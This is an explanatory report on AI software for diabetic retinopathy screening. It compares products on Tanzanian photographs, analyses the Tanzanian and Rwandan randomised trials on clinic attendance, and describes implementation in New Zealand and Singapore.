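The trial team did send photographs abroad, so that graders in Britain could establish which patients had referable DR. Staff removed all identifying details first, and no patient was waiting for the answer. The Act covers only data about an identifiable person, but removing those details may not be enough to exempt a cloud-based tool. The clinic has to match each result to a patient within minutes, and the pattern of blood vessels in the retina differs from person to person, so it is debatable whether such a photograph is ever fully anonymous.

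A server inside Tanzania would avoid the transfer rules, but clinics would still need a connection to reach it. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* (Cleland, Rwiza and colleagues, 2023) recommends investing in such servers, which would also help countries keep control of their data and build collections of local images. A local server could work well for city hospitals.

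Under the Act, even an offline clinic needs a patient's written consent to process health data, unless a health professional supervises the processing for medical reasons. Patients can generally ask that decisions that significantly affect them not be based on software alone. If a laptop containing patients' photographs goes missing, the programme has to notify the Commission without undue delay. The trial team kept its photographs on an encrypted laptop that only authorised staff could use.

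### Why some companies refuse

A company that runs its software in the cloud keeps the code on its own servers, and the clinic receives only the results. For the software to work offline, the company has to install the code on a machine it doesn't control. Cleland and colleagues report that some companies won't do this because they fear losing their intellectual property if someone loses or steals the device.

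The fear of theft is reasonable, because a thief could copy the trained network, which may be the most valuable thing the company owns. Encryption and a licence tied to one machine reduce the risk but don't remove it. A stolen copy would be less useful to a rival than it might seem, since the rival would still need regulatory approval to sell it as a medical device. A company that refuses offline installation loses the clinics with the worst connections, which are often the furthest from an eye doctor.

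### The evidence from Zambia

No licensed DR tool had been trained on African photographs when the team chose its software. Software can perform worse on people who differ from those in its training data, and the back of the eye tends to be darker in people with darker skin. The team therefore wanted published results from an African population.

SELENA+ had been tested on data from neighbouring Zambia. Bellemo, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence using deep learning to screen for referable and vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy*, trained two neural networks on 76,370 photographs from Singapore's national screening programme and combined their outputs. They tested the combined system on 4,504 photographs of 1,574 Zambians with diabetes, whom a mobile unit had screened in five towns in the Copperbelt province in 2012.

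Human graders found referable DR in 697 of the 3,093 eyes. The software had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 89%, so it missed about 54 of those eyes and wrongly flagged about 263 of the others. It detected all but one of the 171 eyes with vision-threatening disease, so the cases it missed were mostly less severe.

This was good evidence that software trained in Singapore could work in southern Africa. It was weaker evidence for rural Tanzania, because the patients came from urban centres and the researchers were testing a model they had trained themselves. But few rival products had any African results, and only SELENA+ met all of the team's requirements.

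### One laptop and a photographer

The team first had to check that its laptop was powerful enough to run SELENA+. EyRIS then installed the software remotely in two to three hours, and the programme's medical photographer learned to use it in less than an hour.

At a screening visit, the photographer puts a drop in each eye, waits 30 minutes for the pupils to widen and takes two photographs of each eye. The photographer then moves the pictures to the laptop, enters a few patient details, drags the image files into a window and clicks a button. A few seconds later, the software labels the patient "Referable" or "Non-referable".

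Cleland and colleagues report that SELENA+ worked well in the field but, as installed, looks only for referable DR. It may therefore clear a patient whom a human grader would refer for signs of glaucoma in the photograph. Most of the people screened are over 50, an age at which other eye diseases are common, so the team doubts that the programme can do without human graders.

Some software already checks for more diseases. In earlier research, a version of SELENA+ detected possible glaucoma with a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 87.2%, according to the 2023 review by Cleland and colleagues. A study in Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, used an offline version of the Medios software that also checks for glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, but assessed only the DR results.

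Adding glaucoma would also increase referrals. If 50 of every 1,000 people screened had it, software with those accuracy figures would find 48 of them and wrongly flag about 122 others. A country with about 50 ophthalmologists might reasonably decide it can't examine so many people. Having a human grader check the flagged photographs first would reduce the number, but those patients would wait longer.

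The other limit is the conversation with the patient after the result. Under the old system, someone phoned the patient weeks later. Now the photographer, who may never have counselled a patient before, has to explain the result, answer questions and persuade a person who sees well to travel to a hospital. The team wrote a script with the help of two discussion groups of people with diabetes. It explains what DR is, how it can damage sight, how referral works and that treatment is safe and effective.

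Photographers can learn to operate the software in an hour, but their new job takes more training than that, because talking with patients may matter as much as the software. In the trial that used SELENA+, nearly twice as many patients with referable DR reached the eye clinic as under the old system, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Patients in the AI group received both an immediate result and advice in person.

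### Four products on the same photographs

When the team made its choice, it had no fair way to compare the accuracy of rival tools. The 2023 review covered 81 studies of AI for DR in low- and middle-income countries, and none tested two products on the same photographs. The reviewers asked for independent tests that name the products, because results for unnamed products are of little use to buyers.

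The same group then ran a comparison, and the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) summarises the results. The researchers found 26 systems, but only four met their criteria, agreed to take part and allowed open publication: Medios AI, MONA, Ophtai and SELENA+. Each analysed the same 2,068 photographs of 689 people from the Kilimanjaro screening programme. Grades from graders in England's national programme served as the correct answers, with a senior grader settling disagreements. None of the companies had used these photographs to develop its software.

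The last two rows of the table are calculations that apply each product's accuracy to 1,000 people, assuming 225 have referable DR, the share the team expected when it planned its trial.

| | Medios AI | SELENA+ | MONA | Ophtai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for referable DR | 93.7% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 83.9% |
| Specificity for referable DR | 70.3% | 72.9% | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| Offline use | Standard | Available | Possible, not standard | Possible, not standard |
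| People with referable DR missed, per 1,000 screened | 14 | 18 | 24 | 36 |
| People referred without it, per 1,000 screened | 230 | 210 | 180 | 163 |

The products that found more disease also sent more people to hospital unnecessarily. Per 1,000 people screened, Medios AI would find 22 more people with referable DR than Ophtai, but it would also refer 67 more people without it, or about three unnecessary referrals for each extra case. This trade-off may come largely from where each company set its referral threshold. Each product's sensitivity and specificity add up to between 163 and 166 points, so none of the four is clearly better at distinguishing people with referable DR from those without it.

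Ungradable photographs explain much of the difference in sensitivity. When the researchers excluded images that the human graders had called ungradable, every product's sensitivity rose, to between 91.2% and 96.6%. Ophtai must have gained at least seven percentage points and Medios AI at most three. This is probably because the graders treated an ungradable image as grounds for referral, as the Tanzanian trial did, so a product that cleared such a patient was marked as missing a referral. A clinic can prevent some of these misses by taking better photographs, or by having the photographer refer anyone whose pictures are plainly unreadable, whatever the software reports.

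All four products did well on the most dangerous disease. Three of them detected all 93 people with proliferative DR, and SELENA+ missed one.

### What a buyer can learn from the comparison

In the comparison, 379 of the 689 people (55%) had referable DR, more than double the share the team expected in ordinary screening. About four out of five people whom Medios AI flagged had referable DR. If 22.5% of patients had it, just under half of those flagged would have it, at the same accuracy. An eye clinic that planned its appointments from the study's proportions would therefore underestimate how many of its new patients needed no treatment.

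There could be fewer unnecessary referrals in ordinary clinics than the low specificity in the table suggests. SELENA+ scored 89% in Zambia and 73% here, but the two studies defined referable disease differently. The Zambian study counted moderate DR as referable, whereas the English graders use a scale on which some moderate cases fall below the referral threshold. When software flags those patients, as it was designed to, the comparison counts them as false alarms. A sample with so much disease probably also includes many people just below the threshold, who are the hardest to classify.

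The study is more useful for ruling products out than for finding the best one, which it was neither designed nor large enough to do. SELENA+ missed about seven more people than Medios AI out of 379, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The ten-point gap between Medios AI and Ophtai is probably not due to chance, but a different threshold might close it. A programme that can't accept missing one case in six would not use Ophtai at its current setting without better photographs or a human check.

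A test on stored photographs also can't show how well a product works during a clinic session, how quickly its maker answers a call for help or what it costs. The 2023 review found almost no public information on prices, except for Cybersight, which the charity Orbis provides free in low- and middle-income countries.

Several companies declined to take part or did not reply, so buyers have no comparable figures for their products. The same thing happened in a much larger test in London by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. Only eight of the 25 invited companies agreed to take part, according to Eyes On Eyecare's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026). Companies that expect to do badly have the most reason to stay out, so the average product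 on the market may be worse than the average product in these tests. A health ministry could require companies to take part before they bid for its contracts.

The London researchers tested eight products, including Remidio's, MONA and Ophtai but not SELENA+. They used images from 202,886 screening visits, enough to measure small differences between products. The smaller study is still more relevant to a Tanzanian buyer because it used photographs from the clinics where the software would be used.

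Tanzania's health ministry has committed to using AI in diabetic eye screening in several regions. The Kilimanjaro team's only candidate was SELENA+, but Medios AI now has European approval, runs offline as standard and has published results from Tanzanian patients. The ministry can consider it too, provided that its approval covers the cameras the hospitals own.

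## Tanzania and Rwanda: results on the day, tested in randomised trials

The Kilimanjaro team could run SELENA+ on a laptop in a district hospital but did not yet know whether it would bring more patients to the eye clinic. Under the old programme, trainee doctors read the photographs two to four weeks after the visit, and only 42% of referred patients attended the clinic.

Cleland and colleagues write that in programmes like this one the same staff often screen patients, follow them up and treat them, so reading photographs takes time away from treatment. Training and quality control for reading were also limited, and nobody knew how accurate the readings were. The number of patients is also growing. An estimated 12.3% of Tanzanian adults have diabetes, after adjusting for age, which is the highest rate in Africa. The estimate for 2011 was 2.3%. Such a steep rise probably reflects better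 surveys as well as more disease.

The team had interviewed 300 patients from the programme. Those who understood that DR can be treated and knew where the referral hospital was were more likely to attend. A short conversation can cover both points, but under the old system it could only happen by phone, weeks later, and only with patients who had one.

### How the Tanzanian trial worked

Between March 2023 and August 2024, the researchers enrolled 2,378 adults with diabetes at screening sessions in 24 hospitals. A team member assigned each person to one of two groups by opening the next in a series of sealed envelopes. Half had their photographs read by SELENA+, heard the result at once and then received face-to-face counselling. The other half got the usual service, with a trainee doctor's reading and a phone call or text message some weeks later. Staff used the same counselling script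 for both groups.

The researchers randomised individuals rather than hospitals, so both groups came from the same clinics over the same months. Good roads or an unusually persuasive nurse at one hospital would have helped both groups about equally.

The main outcome was the share of people with referable DR who attended the eye clinic in Moshi within eight weeks of screening. Graders from England's national programme decided who had referable DR and counted anyone with an ungradable photograph as needing the clinic. The assistant who looked up attendance in the hospital's records did not know which group each patient was in.

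Under this definition, patients count as having failed to attend even if the software wrongly cleared them or the programme never managed to phone them. This is a demanding but fair way to score a screening programme. It also makes the trial's attendance figures look worse than the old programme's 42%, which covered only people the programme had referred.

In January 2024, ten months into enrolment, the researchers changed the trial's eligibility rules, according to its ISRCTN registry entry. They added the neighbouring Arusha region and excluded people who already attended the eye clinic or had received a diabetic eye examination in the past year. The exclusion was sensible because people already under the clinic's care would have gone there whatever the screening team told them.

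### Attendance within eight weeks

The results appeared in *The Lancet Global Health* in October 2026. In the AI group, 35.9% of people with referable DR attended within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the usual group, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's announcement, *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). Those who attended came an average of 10.9 days after screening in the AI group and 36.9 days in the usual group, the International Centre for Eye Health reports.

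When the team planned the trial, it expected 22.5% of participants to have referable DR. If that was right, each group had about 268 such people, of whom about 96 attended in one group and 49 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 17.7 percentage points would then run from roughly 10 to 25 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, though the true effect could be quite a bit smaller or larger than a doubling.

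At the same disease rate, 225 of every 1,000 people screened would have referable DR. Of those, 81 would reach the clinic within eight weeks with the AI service, compared with 41 with the usual service.

Among patients who attended, those in the AI group came 26 days sooner on average than those in the usual group, probably mostly because they did not have to wait for a human reading. If patients in the usual group heard their results after two to four weeks, those who attended came about 9 to 23 days after hearing, compared with 10.9 days in the AI group.

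The wait also affects the attendance figures. Someone in the usual group who got a phone call on day 28 had four weeks left to reach the clinic before the researchers counted them as absent, while someone in the AI group had all eight. Some patients in the usual group probably came later, so a longer follow-up might narrow the gap. In one American study, attendance rose from 32.6% at three months to 55.4% at a year. Cleland and colleagues thought a shorter period would unfairly favour the AI group, and that visits after eight weeks would be less and less related to the screening result. Eight weeks is a reasonable compromise, but the finding that nearly twice as many people in the AI group attended covers only the first two months.

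### Speed, conversation and accuracy

The researchers call their intervention complex because the AI group differed from the other group in several ways. Its patients heard their results immediately from a person in the same room, so nobody had to find a working phone number for them. SELENA+, rather than a trainee doctor, read their images.

The last difference could also have affected referrals. If the trainees missed more disease than the software did, fewer people in the usual group would have got one. In the separate comparison of four products on photographs from the same programme, SELENA+ detected 91.8% of people with referable DR. If it detected the same share in the trial, about 39% of the people it correctly referred would have attended (35.9 divided by 0.918). Accuracy alone could explain the gap only if the trainees detected fewer than half of the people with referable DR. That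 seems unlikely, although a smaller shortfall could explain part of the gap.

The trial therefore can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of the face-to-face conversation. The International Centre for Eye Health suggests only that the way patients received their results may partly explain the difference.

Tanzania's health ministry may not need to know which part of the package produced the gain, because it can adopt all of it, but others do. A clinic that already has a trained grader on site could give same-day results without buying software. A programme that installs the software but still delivers results later would have no reason to expect Tanzania's gain. In the Punjab home visits, for example, printed reports took up to seven days.

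### The Rwandan trial

An earlier trial in Rwanda, RAIDERS, published by Mathenge and colleagues in 2022, comes closer to testing speed on its own. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Orbis's Cybersight AI read the photographs of more than 800 patients and flagged 275 of them, a third, for referral. The researchers then randomised these 275 people. Half learned at once that they needed to see an eye doctor and got a colour-coded report showing how severe their disease was. The other half heard three to five days later, by text message and phone call, after a human grader had read their photographs.

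Everyone in the trial had a positive reading from the same software, so differences in how well readers detect disease could not explain the result, though they might in Tanzania.

In the immediate group, 70 of 136 people (51.5%) attended, compared with 55 of 139 (39.6%) in the delayed group. The difference was 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 24). The p-value was 0.048, and would have been about 0.06 if one fewer person in the immediate group had attended. The trial is reasonable evidence that a same-day result helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

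The trial also does not isolate the effect of speed as cleanly as Leigh and colleagues suggest. The immediate group got a report in the clinic and the delayed group got messages, so the groups differed in how they received their results as well as when. The researchers also excluded people with ungradable photographs. In an ordinary clinic those patients would get no same-day result, so a high rate of ungradable photographs would shrink the benefit.

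Leigh and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as low, but Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, rated it as high because of missing data, reporting that 60.4% of people had dropped out. The low rating is more convincing, because 60.4% is exactly the share of the delayed group who did not go to the eye clinic, and Rahmati and colleagues appear to have mistaken this outcome for missing data. The two reviews also give different follow-up periods, one month in Rahmati and colleagues and 12 months in Leigh and colleagues, so comparing the Rwandan percentages directly with those from elsewhere is unwise.

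*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for DR, reports that the immediate group also came sooner, and that older people, men and people from rural areas were more likely to attend. The rural finding is surprising because rural patients usually have further to travel, but with 275 participants it could easily be due to chance.

Rwandan patients in the delayed group waited days for a result, and Tanzanian patients in the usual group waited weeks. The relative gain from an immediate result was 30% in Rwanda and nearly 100% in Tanzania. This difference would be expected if longer waits cause more patients to miss follow-up, although two trials in different countries can't establish that. The difference suggests that a programme with enough graders could keep some of these patients by reading photographs within a few days.

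### What the pooled studies add

Rahmati and colleagues combined six studies with 20,108 patients and found an odds ratio of 1.89 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.78 to 2.01. This result mostly reflects whether people with diabetes got their yearly eye test at all, because about 87% of the patients came from one American study, at Johns Hopkins clinics, that measured this. A camera in the doctor's office makes it easier to get the test, whether AI or a person reads the pictures.

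The review gives an odds ratio of 4.04, from four studies, for attendance at an eye clinic after screening. An odds ratio compares groups by the number of patients who attended for each one who did not. It exaggerates the difference in attendance rates when attendance is common, so 4.04 does not mean that patients were four times as likely to attend. In the Tanzanian result, for example, the odds ratio was about 2.5, but the attendance rate was just under twice as high.

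Leigh and colleagues combined attendance rates from six studies, including RAIDERS but not the Tanzanian trial, which came out later. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening, with an interval from 1.18 to 3.03. Rahmati and colleagues' headline number is the same only by coincidence, since the two are different measures from different sets of studies. Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as low, mainly because the studies differed widely in the size of the benefit they found. They estimate that 92% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular clinic.

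Two of the six studies compared AI with telling everyone with diabetes to see an eye doctor, rather than with human graders. One, a randomised American trial in young people with diabetes, found that 16 of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result (64%) saw an eye doctor, compared with 18 of the 83 (22%) who got a routine referral. The first group had just learned that something was wrong with their eyes, while most of the second group probably had nothing wrong and less reason to go. This comparison shows that a positive test result motivates people, and a positive result from a human grader might do the same.

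The studies that compare AI with human reading are more useful for a country such as Tanzania. The table lists the four trials that Leigh and colleagues found, plus the new one.

| Country | How the researchers compared the groups | Attended after human reading | Attended after AI reading | What else the AI group got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | Randomised | 18.2% | 35.9% | Counselling in person instead of by phone |
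| Rwanda | Randomised | 39.6% | 51.5% | Colour-coded report |
| China | Six weeks of each, one after the other | 58.4% | 77.8% | Written treatment advice |
| United States | Before and after AI arrived | 12.0% | 35.5% | Nothing reported |
| Thailand | Alternate weeks | 70.9% or 77.3% | 89.1% | Text reminders |

Attendance was 12 to 24 percentage points higher after AI reading in all five. But the Chinese and Thai programmes gave the AI group extra help that might have raised attendance on its own, and the American clinics may have improved in other ways between the two periods. Leigh and colleagues give two figures for the Thai comparison group and report that the smaller of the two resulting gaps was not statistically significant.

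The Thai study used Google's ARDA and is relevant to Yuan and Lee's complaint that nobody had tested whether immediate results bring more people to the eye clinic. It also had a more extreme version of the problem seen in the eleven clinics. The software could not grade 58.3% of the images, and the study counted an ungradable image as grounds for referral. The team took photographs without eye drops from January to March and with them from April. High attendance is a weaker result when people travel because of a bad photograph.

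Leigh and colleagues want researchers to run factorial trials, which test two or more changes at once by randomising each person separately for each change. A screening programme could randomise patients to hear their result the same day or three weeks later, and separately to have a nurse explain it in person or by phone. Comparing the four groups would show how much each change contributes and whether they work better together. Such a trial would be awkward to run because patients assigned to wait and then talk to a nurse in person would have to come back for their result, but diabetes clinics that see the same people every month or two could manage it.

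### The patients who stayed away

In the AI group, 64% of people with referable DR did not reach the eye clinic within eight weeks. For every 1,000 people screened, that would be 144 people, compared with 184 under the usual service. Offline software, a trained photographer and a tested script together reduced the number by about a fifth.

The software would have wrongly cleared about 18 of the 144, based on its accuracy in the four-product comparison. The other 126 would have been told they needed to go and not gone. The researchers counted only visits to the eye clinic in Moshi, so anyone who went to a different hospital is counted as not having gone.

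Counselling doesn't solve practical problems such as the bus fare, a day's lost wages or having no relative to come along. Patients in Punjab who had not followed up a referral gave reasons like these, and some of the same problems probably deter people from travelling to Moshi. Leigh and colleagues recommend helping patients to book the appointment as well as counselling them. Staff in Tanzania could do this at the screening visit, so they wouldn't have to reach patients by phone afterwards.

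The eight-week figure also includes everyone with referable DR, regardless of severity. A delay of a few months may do little harm to a patient with early changes near the macula, but a patient with proliferative disease could go blind in that time. A programme with limited money for follow-up could spend it first on patients with proliferative disease, for example by having a grader in Moshi check the flagged photographs within days and arranging transport for the most urgent cases.

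Attendance is also only a step towards treatment. The researchers record whether patients who attend start the treatment the clinic recommends, and they planned to model the cost for each year of healthy life gained. But they designed the trial to detect a difference in attendance, and Cleland and colleagues say it was too small to test whether more people get treated or keep their sight. The argument that higher attendance protects sight depends on earlier evidence that laser and injections work, and on the assumption that the extra patients get them.

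### What happens to the eye doctors' workload

SELENA+ replaced trainee doctors in reading the photographs. The eye clinic still did the examining and treating, and it had more patients to see because SELENA+ doubled attendance.

To estimate roughly how the workload might shift, suppose a trainee takes two minutes to read one person's photographs and a doctor takes 20 minutes to examine a referred patient (both times are guesses). For 1,000 people screened, the usual service would need about 33 hours of reading and 14 hours of examinations for the 41 people with referable DR who attend, plus time for anyone referred by mistake.

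With the software, no one has to read the images. Examining the 81 people with referable DR who attend takes 27 hours. The software would also wrongly flag about 210 people, based on the 72.9% specificity of SELENA+ in the four-product comparison. If they attend at the same rate as correctly referred patients, about 82 would need examining, which takes another 27 hours. The total is 54 hours, compared with 47 or a little more without the software.

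| For every 1,000 people screened | Usual service | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Hours reading photographs | 33 | 0 |
| Hours examining people with referable DR | 14 | 27 |
| Hours examining people referred by mistake | Not estimated | 27 |

On these guesses, the doctors in Moshi would be about as busy as before. They would spend twice as much time with patients who need them, but half of their examining time would still go to people who did not need to come. The four-product comparison may overstate the number of people wrongly flagged, since some of those it counts do have moderate disease. A human check of the flagged photographs would prevent some of these visits, but patients would no longer get the immediate answer that seems to bring them in.

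Treatment is a harder limit. WHO estimates that 4,200 people per million need laser treatment or injections in the first year of screening, assuming that 6% of the population has diabetes. Tanzania's share is similar, because 12.3% of adults have diabetes and about half the population are children. With 0.8 ophthalmologists per million people, full screening and full attendance would produce about 5,250 new patients for each ophthalmologist in the first year. The number would be about 1,900 at the AI group's attendance rate and about 950 at the usual group's. One ophthalmologist, who also has to operate on cataracts and see all other eye patients, could not treat even 950.

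Low attendance has so far hidden much of this shortage. It rations treatment badly, because it selects the patients who can afford the journey rather than those with the worst disease. A national programme that found more patients and persuaded more of them to come would soon run short of treatment. Tanzania would then have to train more people to give laser and injections, or start with the higher referral threshold that WHO advises.

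The researchers argue that AI lets trained doctors spend less time on photographs and on trips to remote clinics, and gives health workers more time to support patients in person. But Cleland and colleagues also warned in their trial plan that the region's eye staff already can't meet demand and will probably be overwhelmed as diabetes spreads over the next 30 years. After the results came out, they stressed that better screening can prevent blindness only if access to specialist care also improves, according to 焦作网's *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

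Tanzania's health ministry, which worked on the trial, recommended yearly screening for everyone with diabetes in its 2018 guidelines and has committed to using AI in several regions. Eye News reports that the ministry also held a national workshop on diabetic retinopathy in Moshi with the Diabetic Retinopathy Network, which connects eye-care teams.

Both trial regions sent their patients to Kilimanjaro Christian Medical Centre, which has retina specialists, laser and anti-VEGF injections. The ministry can use the same laptop, camera and script in any region with a diabetes clinic, but few regions have a hospital like that. Starting in regions that already have a working laser and someone trained to use it would give the extra patients the best chance of treatment.

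## New Zealand, Singapore and Oman: fitting AI into a national service

Unlike most Tanzanian regions, New Zealand has a public screening programme backed by hospital eye departments. People with diabetes generally have their eyes photographed every two years. But screening rates are low among Pacific peoples (New Zealanders with roots in islands such as Samoa and Tonga), and patients in the usual service often have to travel to a hospital centre during working hours.

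*Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes a pilot that took mobile cameras into seven primary care practices in Pacific communities. Kaiāwhina (lay health workers) learned to take the photographs. The project team also wanted AI to speed up the grading and pick out people who needed to see an ophthalmologist soon. The team recorded 18 months of problems with this part, which many people had expected to be easy because other countries already used such tools.

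### Testing two tools on old photographs

Before using AI on patients, the team ran two commercial tools on photographs that New Zealand already held. A retrospective test like this is cheap and can't harm anyone, but the result depends on who supplies the correct answers. Here local graders did, and graders can be overly cautious about whom they refer. Suppose they refer 100 people, but only 80 need referral. A tool that flags 76 of those 80 and clears the 20 who don't need it has a true sensitivity of 95% but a measured sensitivity of 76%. The Thai study avoided this problem by having a separate panel of specialists decide each case.

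The team also found problems with how the tools handled differences in retinal pigment, even though one had been developed with New Zealand data. This is probably because Pacific people have low screening rates and so contribute few photographs to the national collection. Software developed with local data can therefore still be trained on few images of Pacific eyes.

New Zealand also grades DR on its own scale. Most products follow American or British standards, which don't map directly onto it, so a buyer has fewer products to choose from and has to work out what each product's "refer" result means on the New Zealand scale. Dobson and colleagues don't name the two tools or give their accuracy figures, so other countries can learn from the method but can't use the results to choose a product.

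### Where the AI stage got stuck

Much of the delay came from older computer systems. The local screening system could not share photographs with other parts of the health service. The digital team built workarounds, but these needed a lot of support and would not have worked for a larger programme. The project also needed a new contract with a large multinational company. The privacy and security reviews were out of proportion to a pilot in seven practices, but the team had to go through them in case the pilot succeeded and grew.

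Graders outside the district read some of the images, but staff then had to type the date of each patient's next screening into the local system, one patient at a time. If each entry takes three minutes, a district that screens 10,000 people a year needs 500 hours of typing, more than a quarter of a full-time job. The grading process was on paper.

A faster internet connection would have fixed none of this, because a clinic can have excellent broadband and still have a camera, a grading system and a patient record that don't exchange data. Offline software, such as SELENA+ on a laptop in Tanzania, doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody still has to move the result into the record. *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services*, the plan for a study of AI in poorer areas, cites a finding that poor links between systems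 affect more than half of AI projects.

The kaiāwhina also struggled at first. They could soon operate the cameras, but their photographs weren't good enough for the software, and some patients may have had to come back for another session. Dobson and colleagues describe the early days as "highly stressful for all involved". The team had to put support staff beside the kaiāwhina at several clinics at once for several weeks.

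Other staff had mixed feelings. Some feared for their jobs, and others expected extra work because earlier computer systems had added to it. Some worried about who would be liable if the AI got a case wrong, and there were old disputes between groups, unrelated to the project. Even clinicians who are willing to use AI may still not use it. *Artificial Intelligence and Eye Disease* cites a survey of Swiss eye doctors in which more than 65% were willing to use AI but at most 12.1% did. Only 6.6% said their institution had guidelines for it.

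In June 2026 the New Zealand team was still working through these problems, so the AI stage was delayed but not abandoned. The programme can use the cameras before the AI is ready, because human graders can read the photographs, as ophthalmologists did in Boston. It would still have to find enough graders, which is a reason to continue with the software.

### What the New Zealand team advises

Dobson and colleagues recommend checking early on whether existing computer systems can pass data between the camera, the AI tool and the patient's record. Some projects will have to pay for upgrades before the AI can run. Dobson and colleagues also advise mapping the whole process, from referral to recall, with everyone it affects, and allowing extra time and money for training, purchasing and approvals.

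A project that aims to screen more people should also make sure during planning that there is capacity to grade the extra photographs and treat the extra disease it finds. The paper recommends that services review cases in which the software and the grader disagree, to help improve both.

They argue that the pilot was essential, because a full rollout without it would probably have failed. They have a point about the photographs, since only a trial could have shown how the kaiāwhina would get on. But the paper grading forms and manual recall entry came to light only 18 months into the pilot. A team could have found them before talking to any AI company, by following one patient's file through the system for a day or two.

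### Singapore built the network first

Singapore took these steps in the opposite order. The Singapore Integrated Diabetic Retinopathy Programme began in 2010 with a national network that sent photographs from local clinics to one reading centre. *Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs* (Ta, Goh and colleagues, 2022) reports that the programme grew from about 2,200 screenings in its first year to more than 100,000 in 2019. Several of the paper's authors worked for Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), the government agency that later connected the AI to the programme.

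*Extending the diabetic retinopathy screening intervals in Singapore* (Aravindhan, Fenwick and colleagues, 2024) describes a screening visit to a polyclinic, a large public primary care clinic. A nurse gives eye drops and takes two photographs of each eye, though Ta and colleagues describe photographs without drops, so practice may have varied. Trained graders at the centre read the photographs within an hour, and the patient hears the result during the same visit. Patients who need a specialist get an appointment within a week for proliferative DR and within three months for moderate disease.

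Singapore could therefore give same-day results without AI. Before the programme existed, a report often took two or three weeks. In *RIE项目之一：人工智能眼疾分析系统引入23家综合诊所 每年服务多达20万患者* (2026), published in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, an executive of EyRIS, which makes SELENA+, credits the software with cutting the wait from weeks to an hour. Most of that gain came earlier, from the network and the graders. The software reads a patient's photographs in about three minutes, so it can shorten the hour, but that matters less to patients than no longer waiting weeks.

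### Twenty years from research to use

Singapore's national eye centre, its eye research institute and computer scientists at the National University of Singapore began developing the software together in the early 2000s. The screening programme then gave the researchers much better images, and they trained SELENA+ on photographs from 2010 to 2013. In November 2018 they began a field trial at six polyclinics. Over a year, the software and human graders read the same set of more than 38,000 photographs, and the software did about as well as the graders on vision-threatening disease. A second trial began at six more polyclinics in December 2020.

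IHiS had joined in mid-2018 to connect parts from several suppliers, including the cameras, the network, the AI engine, the reading centre and the hospitals' referral systems. It also had to ensure that reports came back in under an hour. The New Zealand pilot had a digital team and a steering group but no national system to connect to. That lack probably explains more of the difference between the two countries than the software does.

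Accounts conflict on whether SELENA+ has taken over any of the grading in Singapore's polyclinics. Ta and colleagues write that it went into full use at all 23 polyclinics in January 2022 and took over the first reading. But in 2025 Colin Tan, a Singapore ophthalmologist who heads an image reading centre, told a conference that people were still doing all the grading, according to ADA Meeting News' *Specialists explain how to maximize impact of AI-enabled diabetes-related retinopathy screening*. In August 2026 Lianhe Zaobao reported that the 23 polyclinics use SELENA+ for 120,000 to 200,000 people a year and that people still review the reports. These accounts are consistent if the software has been reading alongside the graders without replacing any of them.

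Moving from the first research to routine use took about 20 years, and the labour-saving step was still only planned in August 2026. The programme had little reason to hurry because its graders were already accurate and fast. A country with no graders has a stronger reason to let software decide alone, but it usually also has fewer people who would notice the software's errors.

### How much reading is left for people

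Under the planned arrangement, known as the semi-automated model, SELENA+ reads every patient's photographs first. If it finds nothing that needs a referral, the report goes out without human review. A grader reads the rest, including the unclear cases, and decides who goes to an eye clinic. The Thai calculation included the same arrangement, but with specialists instead of technician graders checking the flagged patients.

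The case for using AI in Singapore's national screening service rests on a cost study by Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*. Using the records of 39,006 people screened in 2015, they compared the actual cost with the simulated costs of using the software alone and using it followed by human graders. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* lists the accuracy figures used in the model. Sensitivity was 89.9% in all three arrangements. Specificity was 99.2% for graders, 81.8% for the software alone and 99.6% for the software followed by graders.

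The table applies those figures to 1,000 people, 60 of whom have referable DR. Aravindhan and colleagues found about the same share at four polyclinics, where 587 of 9,407 people had referable DR or macular oedema. The costs come from the study and are in US dollars.

| Out of 1,000 people screened | Graders only | Software alone | Software, then graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose photographs a grader reads | 1,000 | 0 | 225 |
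| Referable DR found (of 60) | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Referred without it | 8 | 171 | 4 |
| Total referrals | 62 | 225 | 58 |
| Cost per patient per year | $77 | $66 | $62 |

The figure of 225 people left for graders is close to the programme's results in practice. Tan reported that SELENA+ flagged 23% of cases, so graders would not have to read the other 77%. At four photographs per patient, they would read about 920 of the 4,000 photographs from 1,000 patients. Across the whole programme, they would read photographs from between 28,000 and 46,000 people a year, instead of 120,000 to 200,000.

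Lianhe Zaobao reports an expected saving of about half the workload, although only 23% of cases are left for graders. Both figures can be right because normal photographs are quicker to grade. If a flagged case takes a little over three times as long as a normal one, the remaining 23% account for half of the original hours.

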